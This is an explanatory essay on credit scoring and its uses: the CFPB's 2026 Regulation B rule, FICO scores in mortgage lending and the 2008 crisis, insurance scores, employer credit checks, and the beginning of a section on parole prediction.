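On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the effects test from Regulation B. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral practice breaks the federal rule only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to help or harm people with that trait. The change followed an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to abandon liability based on a practice's effects as far as possible.

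In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reads the Act as a ban on intentional discrimination because it only forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race or another protected trait. The Fair Housing Act forbids a seller to refuse or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on that wording about consequences when it held in 2015 that the law covers unintended effects. The CFPB says the Federal Reserve Board was wrong in the 1970s to rely on committee reports instead of the text. It also argues that fear of lawsuits over unequal results might push lenders to take race into account, which the Act exists to prevent, or discourage them from trying new methods.

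About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most of them opposed it. Some critics argued from the text, noting that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself. They also pointed out that the Act tells courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. Others relied on history. The Senate report of 1976 names *Griggs* as a guide, Congress rejected bills in the 1990s that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, and the federal appeals court for the western states has held that the Act covers unintended effects.

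The critics' best point concerns another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and does not mention consequences, yet in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it too covers unintended effects. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this, and that the credit Act has no neighbouring section about effects to guide its interpretation. That distinction is fair but narrow. Some supporters of the rule also dismissed the 1976 reports because Congress had written the key sentence two years earlier. But Congress had those reports when it re-enacted the whole Act, including that sentence, in 1976, which weakens their argument. A court that puts the text first could still side with the CFPB.

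Courts will interpret the Act for themselves, because a 2024 Supreme Court ruling means they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Borrowers can still sue under the Act itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the CFPB's rule in a federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB did not properly weigh the costs or answer the comments, and that the agency's acting head had no authority to issue it. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers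 filed in Boston's federal district on 29 October. Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

The rule also closed off the nearest equivalent in American credit law to Fair's visible target. Since 1976 the Act has allowed "special purpose" credit programmes, which let a lender openly offer loans to a group that would otherwise have trouble getting them. Banks and other for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes, and they may not put those traits on a scorecard either. The CFPB reasons that such a programme discriminates against everyone outside the group, and that fifty years of anti-discrimination law have reshaped the market since Congress allowed these programmes.

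Large lenders still have reasons to check their scorecards for unequal effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and New York, Illinois and other states have their own laws. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, also warns that lenders can still be liable. One commenter on the proposal expected banks to leave their compliance programmes largely unchanged.

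The loss is greatest for people who want a credit card or a car loan in a state without such a law. If the lender in the table had refused a Black applicant because she had held her job for only two years, she could once have asked a federal agency to examine whether a rent record would serve as well as the lender's five-year rule. Under the new regulation, she would need evidence that the lender chose the rule in order to exclude Black applicants. Her notice would accurately give the reason as "length of employment", but that would not help her prove the lender's intent.

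## FICO scores in mortgage lending since 1995

Fair Isaac had built each scorecard from one lender's records, and an applicant's length of employment could decide the outcome. The FICO score, launched in 1989, is a general score that the credit bureaus calculate from their own files and sell to any lender, and it does not count length of employment. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, notes that the score also leaves out income and occupation because the bureaus would have found them too costly to collect and keep up to date. The bureaus regularly recorded how people handled loans and credit cards, so the score depends entirely on borrowing.

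Fair Isaac made agreements with all three national bureaus, and each sells a FICO score on the same scale, from 300 to 850. In its marketing the company describes five factors and gives the share of the variation in scores that each one explains, which *Credit Scores* reports:

| Factor | Share | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Paying on time |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Owing little compared with one's credit limits |
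| Length of credit history | 15% | Having had accounts for many years |
| New credit | 10% | Few recent applications |
| Credit mix | 10% | Experience with both cards and instalment loans |

A lender no longer needed years of its own records to score applicants, and a borrower who moved to a new city kept her credit record. But a late payment that once mattered to a few stores now lowered the score that almost every lender checked. Ellen Marsh's four-month delay with the furniture dealer would have counted against her with a card issuer, a car lender and a bank. The three credit bureaus' files differ, so most people have three slightly different FICO scores.

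### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the 660 line

Congress created the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make new ones. The companies keep some of the loans and pool others, then sell investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. Lenders therefore wanted to make loans that the companies would buy, which in the early 1990s meant following thick books of rules. A loan officer assembled a file on the applicant's debts, job, income and house, and the loan got a grade from A to D. Two analysts at the rating agency Standard & Poor's later wrote that one lender's A− looked much like another's B.

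Mortgage brokers, who earned a commission on each loan, made credit files less reliable. They merged reports from several bureaus into one and could correct entries by hand. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac added rules to stop these practices. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that the rules became so rigid that nobody who followed them exactly would ever have made a loan.

Fannie Mae tried to train software to reproduce the decisions of underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications. Such software was fast and consistent, but it copied people's judgments instead of predicting defaults. Freddie Mac used its records of past mortgages to estimate how likely a new one was to default, given the borrower's income, the size of the loan compared with the value of the house, and other facts. For credit history it used the FICO score, which brokers could not edit, instead of the credit bureaus'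 raw data. Freddie Mac did not explain this choice even to Fair Isaac.

Lenders could use Freddie Mac's software, Loan Prospector, from February 1995. On 11 July the company wrote to the industry that a FICO score of 660 was the threshold for prime loans, the ones it considered safe enough to buy. Fannie Mae had adopted the same threshold by October. People in the industry said Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected.

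Freddie Mac's research had found that borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. The company intended 660 as a guide, and other strengths in an application could make up for a lower score. But lenders, investors and regulators soon treated 660 as the boundary between prime lending and "subprime" lending to people with weaker credit.

### Scores and subprime lending

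Before 1995, credit rating agencies described a pool of mortgages by its overall features, such as its average interest rate. Standard & Poor's worked with Freddie Mac on Loan Prospector and then sold its own software, LEVELS, which estimated losses loan by loan. Standard & Poor's also tested other companies' underwriting software against FICO scores, which pressured those companies to use the scores. In 1998, half of prime mortgage files and 30 per cent of non-prime ones included a credit score, and by 2003 virtually all of them did.

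An investor could now use borrowers' scores to estimate the losses on a pool of loans. In an invented example, a pool contains 1,000 loans of equal size. In the past, 1 per cent of people with scores like those of the first 600 borrowers defaulted, as did 10 per cent of people with scores like those of the other 400. The investor expects 6 + 40 = 46 defaults. If each default costs 40 per cent of the loan, the pool will lose 1.84 per cent of its value, and the investor can buy it if the interest more than covers that loss.

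Poon argues that FICO scores changed the purpose of assessing mortgage borrowers. Under what she calls "control-by-screening", a lender rejects applicants it considers unacceptable. Under "control-by-risk", it accepts people with low scores and charges them more. First Franklin, a subprime lender, used the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had adopted the score for screening, but private lenders could also use it to make fine distinctions among borrowers below 660. Sales of new subprime securities rose from $37 billion in the first quarter of 2003 to $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Over about the same period, loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards fell from 62 to 35 per cent of new mortgages.

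Poon's best evidence that investors needed a common measure comes from Fannie Mae. When critics objected around 2000 that the FICO formula was secret, Fannie Mae stopped using the scores to assess individual loans but still required lenders to submit them. Poon infers that investors needed the scores to compare Fannie Mae's securities with others. Lenders could therefore have judged applicants without FICO scores, though selling the loans would have been harder. Her documents and interviews cannot show how much smaller subprime lending would have been without a shared score.

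### Explanations of the 2008 losses

Subprime borrowers began to default in large numbers at the end of 2006, after interest rates rose and the housing bubble collapsed. If the default rate among the 400 weaker borrowers in the invented pool tripled to 30 per cent, the pool would have 126 defaults and lose 5.04 per cent of its value, even with every score calculated correctly and the weaker borrowers still more likely to default. A score ranks people by risk but does not forecast how many will default in a bad year. Investors who read past default rates as forecasts were also assuming that those rates would continue.

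Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy, in *Credit Scores*, find that a widely used score was notably worse at distinguishing defaulters from other borrowers during the 2007–2009 crisis. They also cite earlier work by Albanesi and others that found a marked rise in missed mortgage payments among people with high scores. This counts against the popular explanation that the losses came only from lending to people with bad credit.

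Bhide (2017) argues that American government rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on FICO scores, and that this helps to explain why the United States turned far more of its loans into securities than Europe did. His account fits well with Poon's, since the 1995 letter came from a company that Congress had created, but Poon gives less weight to the rules and more to the practical work of spreading one score through the industry.

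Demyanyk and Loutskina (2015), in *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage*, compared banks with mortgage companies that belonged to the same banking groups but faced looser rules. The mortgage companies made riskier loans, to people with lower scores and lower incomes. Both could buy the same scores, so the scores alone cannot explain the difference.

Lenders who planned to sell a loan also had less reason to look beyond the score. In a 2010 article, Benjamin Keys and colleagues compared loans to borrowers with scores just above and just below 620, a common cut-off for selling loans. The two groups were almost equally risky, but the loans above the cut-off, which were easier to sell, defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked those applicants less carefully. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later objected that lenders had taken the cut-off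 from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines and checked people below it more closely whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Under either explanation, lenders used the score as a substitute for examining the file, but only Keys and colleagues attributed this to the sale of loans.

In 2008 some politicians blamed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the subprime loans. Poon argues that Fannie Mae began underwriting such loans only in 2006, to win back lost business. But the two companies held about $170 billion of private subprime securities, which they had bought because the rating agencies gave the securities their top grade.

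### A letter from a couple with high scores

After the crisis, Wells Fargo asked Linda Falcão, a civil rights lawyer, and her husband for a "motivational letter" when they applied for a mortgage. Their scores ranged from the high 700s into the 800s, they had no debts, and they wanted to borrow less than half the value of the house. Falcão writes in MomsRising's *Wells Fargo wants to know what's a-brewin' in my uterus* that the bank told them to explain why they wanted the house and to discuss their commute, their other property and any "increase/decrease in family size". Two bank representatives refused to excuse them. The couple sent a bland letter saying, among other things, that they did not plan to change the size of their family, and they got the loan. Falcão then complained to the federal housing department under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination because of family status.

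Lipartito reads Wells Fargo's request for a letter as a return to narrative by lenders who had lost faith in abstract systems, but there may be a narrower explanation. According to Mortgage Professional's *U.S. Wells Fargo asks for essay in mortgage application*, the bank insisted on the letter because the couple had not yet sold their old home. A lender could reasonably wonder whether they would live in the new house, which a credit score doesn't show. But the bank had no good reason to ask about children. A credit manager in 1925 might have asked the same question, though Wells Fargo also had the couple's credit scores.

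### Accuracy and access for different groups

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) matched credit records with Social Security data and found that scores did not act as proxies for race. Federal Reserve staff examined the full credit records of 301,536 people in June 2003 and again in December 2004. In every demographic group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on a debt. Average scores differed considerably between groups, and were lower for Black people, Hispanic people and adults under 30.

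To test whether a scoring formula used proxies for race, the staff re-estimated it using only people of a single race. Any fact that had earned points only because it signalled race would have lost its weight in this sample. The scores hardly changed. A similar test for age did change them, because the length of a credit history partly stood in for age, although it also predicted repayment independently of age.

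Scores also overestimated the credit risk of some groups and underestimated that of others. On average, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than other people with similar scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. Black borrowers also appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. The Federal Reserve lacked data on wealth and job histories, so it could not fully explain these gaps.

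The Federal Reserve judged that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, and it found no compelling evidence that any group had gained or lost markedly more than others. But scoring had spread so much earlier that little direct evidence of its effect remained. The best-known direct comparison, a 2002 article by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn, used Freddie Mac's own data. It reported that Loan Prospector predicted defaults better than human underwriters and would have approved more low-income and minority borrowers. The sample included only loans that lenders had already made, so, like Durand's, it left out applicants whom lenders had rejected.

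A score can be right on average for a group and still be poor at telling its members apart. In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 200 who would default:

| | Defaults in the lower-scoring half | Defaults in the higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Group with full records | 180 of 500 (36%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Group with sparse records | 120 of 500 (24%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

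A lender that accepts a default rate of up to 10 per cent approves half of the group with full records and nobody in the group without them, although 800 people in each group would repay. The lender applies the same limit to both groups, and the harm comes from the missing information.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores in the American mortgage market were less precise for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contained less information. Using a model of how lenders behave, rather than an experiment, they estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approval rates.

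Albanesi and Vamossy disagree about the cause, blaming the scoring formula more than the credit files. They used anonymous Experian records from 2004 to 2015 for a nationally representative panel of a million households. Their machine-learning model combined 79 facts from each file to predict the same event as ordinary credit scores, a payment 90 days late. They trained it on one quarter's records and tested it on records from two years later, so the training data didn't include the outcomes the model had to predict.

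They then compared the model's ranking with the conventional score's. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the conventional score ranks the defaulter as riskier about 85 per cent of the time, and the model does so about 91 per cent of the time. They calculated that the score put 41 per cent of people in the wrong risk category, including 70 per cent of those it placed in "near prime" and 26 per cent of those it placed in "superprime", the safest category. Part of this difference arises because people in a middle category can belong either higher or lower, while people in the top one can only belong lower.

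The 41 per cent figure depends partly on how far the model can be trusted, because nobody can observe one person's true probability of default. The model's predictions came within five percentage points of the actual default rate in every category, which is a good reason to trust it. It gave more weight than the FICO score to amounts owed (49 per cent) and less to the length of the credit history (8 per cent), which helped young people and, in most cases, minority borrowers. The improvement was largest for people with thin credit files, which suggests that some of the noise in their scores comes from the formula, though no formula can use payments that were never recorded.

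### People with thin files or none

Someone who pays rent, electricity and phone bills in cash for twenty years may have no credit score. The classic FICO score requires at least one account open for six months. The CFPB estimated that 11 per cent of consumers had no score, and they were disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups. Recent immigrants leave their credit histories behind, and the Federal Reserve found that their files looked like those of young people, who repay less well. It suggested adding rent, regular bills and records from immigrants' home countries to credit files.

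In 2022 the federal housing regulator approved two newer credit scores for mortgages. Both can count rent, utility and phone payments "when available", according to the ABA Banking Journal. Most landlords do not report rent payments to the credit bureaus, so the change helps few renters unless more landlords do so.

Other lenders specialise in people with weak or short credit histories, but these borrowers can still be judged by their credit scores. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study of an American data science team that was supposed to match such borrowers with suitable lenders but ended up sorting them by whether their scores were above 500.

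Kenya has gone further in using other records. According to a World Bank survey that Mwesigwa and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of adults there borrow from mobile-money providers, and 25 per cent borrow only from them. Lenders have looked at phone companies' logs of money transfers and airtime purchases to score people whom credit bureaus cover poorly. Safaricom has more than 95 per cent of the country's telecommunications and financial technology data. The researchers saw staff use technical and legal workarounds to put together data from unconventional sources.

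So far, more data has not made this lending safe. Defaults on digital loans have run as high as 40 per cent, some loans cost more than 100 per cent a year, and critics accuse lenders of shaming debtors in public. Lenders have responded by gathering still more data. The researchers followed the people who built the scores and did not measure how accurate the scores were, so their study does not show how much of this failure comes from poor data, costly loans or borrowers' poverty. They cite a study of a phone company in Rwanda which found that airtime top-ups alone worked about as well as much more intrusive data.

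### Two competing mortgage scores

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relied on the classic FICO score for about two decades, even after newer versions came out. A 2018 law made it possible for other companies to compete. In April 2026 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), announced the first new mortgage scores in decades, according to its *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). The new scores are Fair Isaac's FICO 10T and a rival company's VantageScore 4.0. Both use "trended" data, which show how a person's balances have changed over time.

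Since September 2026, every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has been able to use VantageScore 4.0, and 37 per cent of the conventional applications in Fannie Mae's system that month included a VantageScore 4.0 score. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) gives the schedule for FICO 10T as pilot loans in December 2027, a limited release in April 2028 and general use in September 2028. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many buyers with small down payments, will accept both scores from 1 January 2027.

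Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjust their charges by credit score, so the choice of score can change what a borrower pays. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage said the company had seen people with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that could save them thousands of dollars. But a loan officer told Once that people with long credit histories, including herself, may score lower on VantageScore 4.0. Sinnock (2026) reports in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had unified their pricing for the two kinds of score by late September.

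Competition may make scores cheaper, but if lenders can pick whichever score is higher for each borrower, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will receive more loans whose scores are too high. Loans with a score of 700 will then default more often than before.

### How people got to see their scores

Lenders used FICO scores for a decade before the public could see them. In Poon's account, mortgage brokers, whom Freddie Mac had hoped to restrain, brought the scores to public attention by blaming them when buyers were turned down. Consumer advocates protested, and California gave people a right to their scores in 2000. Fair Isaac feared a similar federal rule, so it set up a website where people could buy their scores and advertised it during the Super Bowl in January 2003. A federal law enacted that December lets people buy a score from a credit bureau at a reasonable price. It also requires mortgage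 lenders to give applicants the score they used and the main factors that lowered it.

A person who knows her score can pay down her card balances, which may raise the score within weeks. She can also put off applying for new cards and dispute mistakes in her file. But she cannot change the weights or make her accounts age faster, and an accurate late payment can stay on her file for seven years. Adding a statement to her file does not affect the score either. If Marsh wrote that she had been ill when she paid the furniture dealer late, a loan officer could read the explanation, but her score would stay the same.

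The score a mortgage applicant sees may also differ from the one her lender uses. In 2012 the CFPB compared scores sold to consumers with scores sold to lenders and found that about one person in five would fall into a different credit category. An applicant today may have been watching a classic FICO score while her lender uses VantageScore 4.0.

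## Insurers and employers who read credit records as signs of character

In 1993 Fair Isaac began selling insurers a score that predicted home insurance claims from credit files, and in 1995 it released one for car insurance. The formula used the same kinds of facts as a FICO score and contained nothing about honesty or care, but insurers were soon describing it as a measure of both. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, reports that in 2002 an insurance executive told a Michigan hearing that people who are irresponsible about debts are probably the same people who drive through stop signs.

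### What an insurance score predicts

An insurance score predicts losses from a customer's claims, not whether the customer will pay the premium. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) explains that analysts build it the same way as a credit score, but from old insurance policies and the claims that followed. Most models predict the loss ratio, which is the amount an insurer pays in claims divided by the premiums it receives. Premiums already reflect age and driving record, so a difference in loss ratios points to claims costs that those factors don't account for.

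In an invented example, an insurer charges 200 drivers $1,000 each. The half with clean credit files have claims totaling $60,000, and the half with several late payments have claims totaling $90,000. The loss ratios, or claims divided by premiums, are 0.6 and 0.9. To make both 0.75, the insurer would charge the first group $800 each and the second $1,200. Its premium income would stay at $200,000, with the second group's increase paying for the first group's discount.

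Real differences can be larger. Consumer Federation of America (2023) found that drivers with poor credit pay 115 per cent more than drivers with excellent credit. Briefs' *Four States Move To Ban Insurers From Using Credit History* (2026) cites a NerdWallet figure of 69 per cent, but that compares poor credit with good rather than excellent credit.

Competition spread the practice. An insurer that ignored scores while its rivals used them would lose the customers its rivals charged less and keep the ones they charged more. By the time of the FTC's report, the fifteen largest car insurers all used scores.

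### The FTC's study of car insurance

Congress ordered the study in 2003. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained policies covering July 2000 to June 2001 from five insurers that together had 27 per cent of the market, and sorted the drivers into ten equal groups by score. Insurers paid nearly twice as much for damage that the lowest-scoring group did to other people's property as for damage that the highest-scoring group did. After the FTC allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Low scorers made more claims but not larger ones, except under the type of cover that includes theft.

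These are averages, and most people in every group cost the insurer nothing. The lowest group made about 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so at least 88 of those cars had none.

Adding scores to the model raised the average predicted cost of claims by 10 per cent for Black customers and 4.2 per cent for Hispanic customers, and lowered it by 1.6 per cent for white customers and 4.9 per cent for Asian customers. To test whether scores were standing in for race, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model. The increases for Black and Hispanic customers shrank only to 8.9 and 3.5 per cent. Scores also predicted claims among customers of the same race. The FTC concluded that scores had little effect as a proxy for race, but it could not build a score that narrowed the gap between groups and still predicted well. Black customers still pay more on average when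 insurers use scores, for reasons that may include past discrimination in lending and housing.

One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented. According to insideARM, she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", which insurers had supplied. The researchers had checked the result against a separate claims database and found much the same pattern for the same year, which partly answers her objection. But that database belonged to ChoicePoint, which also sold insurance scores.

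### Legislators ask why

The FTC listed several reasons a late payment might predict a claim. A person who is careful with bills may also drive carefully. Money trouble may distract a driver, or make it harder to pay for a small repair without claiming. People with low scores may share cars and so drive each one further, or spend less on maintenance. The FTC could test only the maintenance explanation. If neglected repairs were the main cause, scores should have mattered much less for new cars. Drivers with the lowest scores cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those with the highest among the oldest cars, and 1.68 times as much among the newest, so maintenance explains little. The FTC found too little evidence to choose among the other explanations.

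Insurers said the reason was irrelevant, but lawmakers disagreed. Kiviat studied their arguments in more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from state and federal debates. By the late 1990s, most regulators accepted that scores predicted claims. American car insurance usually treats a price as fair if it matches the expected cost, so by that standard the evidence should have been enough to justify using the scores.

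Lawmakers wanted an explanation of the link between credit scores and insurance claims that showed who was to blame. They had few objections when the explanation was personal irresponsibility, but many more when Jay Bradford, the Arkansas insurance commissioner, offered a different one in 2009. Bradford said that poorer people choose lower deductibles (the part of a loss the customer pays) and have to claim for a $400 repair that a richer driver would pay for. By his account, the score reflected a lack of money. At a congressional hearing in 2010, Representative Al Green asked repeatedly whether scores predicted accidents or only claims, and a witness finally said he had seen no study showing that they predicted accidents.

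Lawmakers also asked how people came to have low scores. A Michigan legislator objected that his grandparents would pay more because they had always paid cash. Georgia's commissioner asked why a blank left by a lender in a customer's file should count against the customer.

States usually responded by requiring insurers to make exceptions. Twenty-nine adopted all or part of a model law that covers serious illness, a death in the family, divorce, identity theft, long unemployment and military deployment overseas. Ellen Marsh could cite her illness to a car insurer in one of these states and ask it to disregard her late payment. The law allowed for personal circumstances, as the "Remarks" line on the old bureau card had, but only for misfortunes on the list and for people who knew to ask.

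Kiviat points out that people choose to divorce or to join the army, so lawmakers were protecting respectable choices as well as bad luck. They found it much harder to make an exception for low pay or for the effects of discrimination, and only one state listed predatory lending.

### Does the correlation justify the price?

Critics of the FTC's report said that without a demonstrated connection between credit and losses, insurers could set prices by hair colour (Consumer Federation of America, 2007). Noel Capon made a similar complaint about scorecards that used the first letter of a surname.

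Insurers had two replies. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association, quoted in ProgramBusiness' *Congress to Hear FTC Report on Credit-Based Insurance Scores on Friday*, said that scores reduce the "subsidization of bad risks by good ones" and that most people therefore pay less. The FTC's estimates support his claim about most people. It expected scores to lower predicted costs for 59 per cent of customers, by a median of 13 per cent, and raise them for 41 per cent, by a median of 16 per cent. Michael Miller, an actuary who had co-written an industry study, gave the other reply at a Florida hearing in 2009. He said that past accidents do not cause future ones either, and that no factor insurers use would pass a test that required proof of cause.

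Most of the lawmakers wanted only a believable explanation, not the proof of cause that Miller rightly says is too much to demand. Such an explanation has practical uses. If people with low scores claim more because they drive further, an insurer could record mileage and stop charging low scorers who rarely drive for other people's miles. If they claim more because they cannot afford small repairs, the score still predicts the insurer's costs correctly, but the higher price is a charge for being short of money. The correlation is enough to show that a price matches a group's average cost, but whether the group's members ought to bear that cost depends on the explanation, which nobody has established.

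The public seems to share the lawmakers' instinct. In a nationally representative survey reported in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat found that Americans drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data even after being told that the data predicted claims or defaults. Regulators have likewise barely objected to devices that record how sharply a driver brakes, since it is easy to accept that hard braking is linked to accidents.

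Outright bans are rare because they shift costs to other customers. When polls suggested that Oregon voters would pass one in 2006, the industry spent $5 million telling people with good credit that they would be subsidising people with bad credit, and opinion turned against the ban. Briefs lists three states that ban the use of credit history in car insurance (California, Hawaii and Massachusetts) and three that ban it in home insurance (California, Maryland and Massachusetts). Michigan insurers may not use it to set rates or refuse a policy, but may consider it when offering instalment plans, according to the Miami Herald. Experian's *Which States Restrict the Use of Credit Scores in Determining Insurance Rates?* also lists Oregon and Utah as having strict limits. Legislators proposed new bans in Iowa, New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania in 2026. The New York bill would also stop car insurers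 from using education, income and zip codes, according to Insurance Business' *New York proposes credit score ban, zip code limits in auto insurance*.

### How employers read a credit report

About half of American employers check at least some applicants' credit. They receive a credit report, which is a consumer report under the 1970 Act, but not a credit score. Kiviat (2017), in *An inside view of credit checks in hiring*, notes that employers have nothing like a lender's formula for working out what the entries mean for a job.

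Employers who check credit reports try to work out the story behind the entries. For *The art of deciding with data* (2019), Kiviat interviewed 57 people who make hiring decisions. Most thought credit history revealed something about moral character, but most also thought good people could have bad credit. They guessed from the report what had happened, or called the applicant to ask. They usually forgave job loss, divorce and medical bills if the applicant brought them up and sounded sorry enough.

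People who read credit reports for employers differed on which problems they would forgive. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions*, Kiviat describes a woman who took an unpaid Best Buy card as a sign of frivolous spending, and a man who thought the customer might have been refusing to pay for faulty electronics. Several readers admitted they were more lenient about student debt because they or their children had it. A headhunter approved two candidates whose credit had suffered from a divorce and a mistaken foreclosure, but a wealthy superior rejected both.

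The credit manager of 1925 worked in much the same way, but he was deciding about credit, and he could eventually see from his ledger whether he had been right. Employers also run the checks to protect themselves. If an employee steals, the firm can show regulators or clients that it ran a check. One company had a rule to overlook medical debt only if the report labelled it as medical, so it rejected a man who had put his hospital bills on credit cards. An applicant who said an entry was wrong might have to get the bureau to correct it first, which can take months, and employers rarely held the job open.

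### Do credit records predict how people work?

Kiviat wrote in 2017 that there was no good evidence linking credit reports to behaviour at work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring* describes research by Sabrina Volpone and colleagues, who concluded that credit screening does little to ensure good hires and may disadvantage Black applicants. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has argued that such checks can break discrimination law for that reason. It has mostly lost in court, and one court noted that the Commission checked credit for most of its own jobs.

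State bans on employer credit checks let economists compare how job seekers fared before and after employers lost the information. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, used a national survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013. They studied unemployed people who had recently failed to meet essential expenses, a group likely to have poor credit. After a ban, these people's rate of finding work rose by 28 per cent compared with similar people in other states, which meant they found a job about seven weeks sooner. These job seekers also kept their new jobs longer, which is evidence against the idea that their credit reports had correctly marked them as bad workers.

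Other people may have lost the jobs that went to applicants with poor credit after states banned employer credit checks. *No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, found that employment rose by between 3.7 and 7.5 per cent in neighbourhoods with average scores below about 620, and fell in relative terms where averages were between 630 and 650. It also found, from 74 million online job advertisements, that employers in low-score areas began asking more often for degrees and experience. Unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by one percentage point relative to white people. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change in overall employment.

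Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on employer credit checks lowered Black job seekers' rate of finding work by 3 percentage points. The bans also raised new Black employees' rate of involuntary job loss by 4 points. Lawmakers had expected the bans to help Black Americans, who have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson attribute the result to interviews and other ways of screening, which were about 60 per cent noisier for Black applicants than for white ones. An interviewer who misjudges a capable Black applicant may change his mind when he sees a clean credit report, but the bans remove that report. Many Black applicants have clean reports despite the group's lower average score, and they lose the most from the bans.

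The rise in involuntary job losses also suggests that the reports contained some information about who would suit a job, which weakens Kiviat's claim that there was no evidence of this. Friedberg and colleagues found that bans helped people in financial trouble, but their sample had too few Black job seekers to test Bartik and Nelson's result. Both findings can be true, because people with bad credit and Black applicants are overlapping groups, and many people belong to only one of them. Bans do seem to help people with the worst records, while somewhat hurting applicants whom a report would have helped.

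Other work suggests that credit reports matter less than either side supposes. Chicago Booth's *A Nobel Laureate on the Limits of Evidence-Based Policy* cites research by Will Dobbie and colleagues, who found that a bad credit report had no measurable effect on hiring. They studied what happened when old bankruptcies dropped off people's files, a weaker test than a ban, which also hides every missed payment.

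New York became the eleventh state to restrict employers' use of credit history when its law took effect on 18 April 2026, according to Fuchs, in *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers' Use of Credit*. The others are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, and several cities have their own rules. New York employers may still check the credit history of applicants for police work, jobs that require a security clearance and jobs with authority over $10,000 or more of other people's money. The law also forbids credit bureaus to include credit history in most reports they sell to employers. Fuchs thinks the bureaus may challenge this rule as conflicting with the federal Act.

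## Parole prediction, from Burgess's table to COMPAS

Parole means releasing a prisoner before the sentence ends, under supervision and on conditions. Parole boards were holding hearings to decide which prisoners to trust before anyone offered them a formula. By 1925 forty-six American states allowed parole, and under many of their laws a board, rather than a judge, decided how long a prisoner served, within wide limits. In Minnesota a well-behaved man convicted of second-degree robbery could serve anything from about nineteen months to more than ten years.

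The Minnesota board's rules of 1911 required it to consider a prisoner's "character, capacity, habits, tendencies and attitude", but no rule specified how much weight to give each. Character and capacity were also on the credit manager's list. A prisoner had to give a truthful history of his life or lose his chance of parole, and the board did not have to listen to his lawyer. Unlike many of the merchants in the Mercantile Agency's ledgers, he knew who was judging him.

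### Burgess's table

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, of 3,000 men paroled from three state prisons. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains how Burgess went about it. He compared the men on 21 facts, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. If men with a given answer broke parole less often than the whole group did, everyone with that answer got one point. Burgess then added up each man's points and calculated how often men with similar totals had broken parole:

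| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
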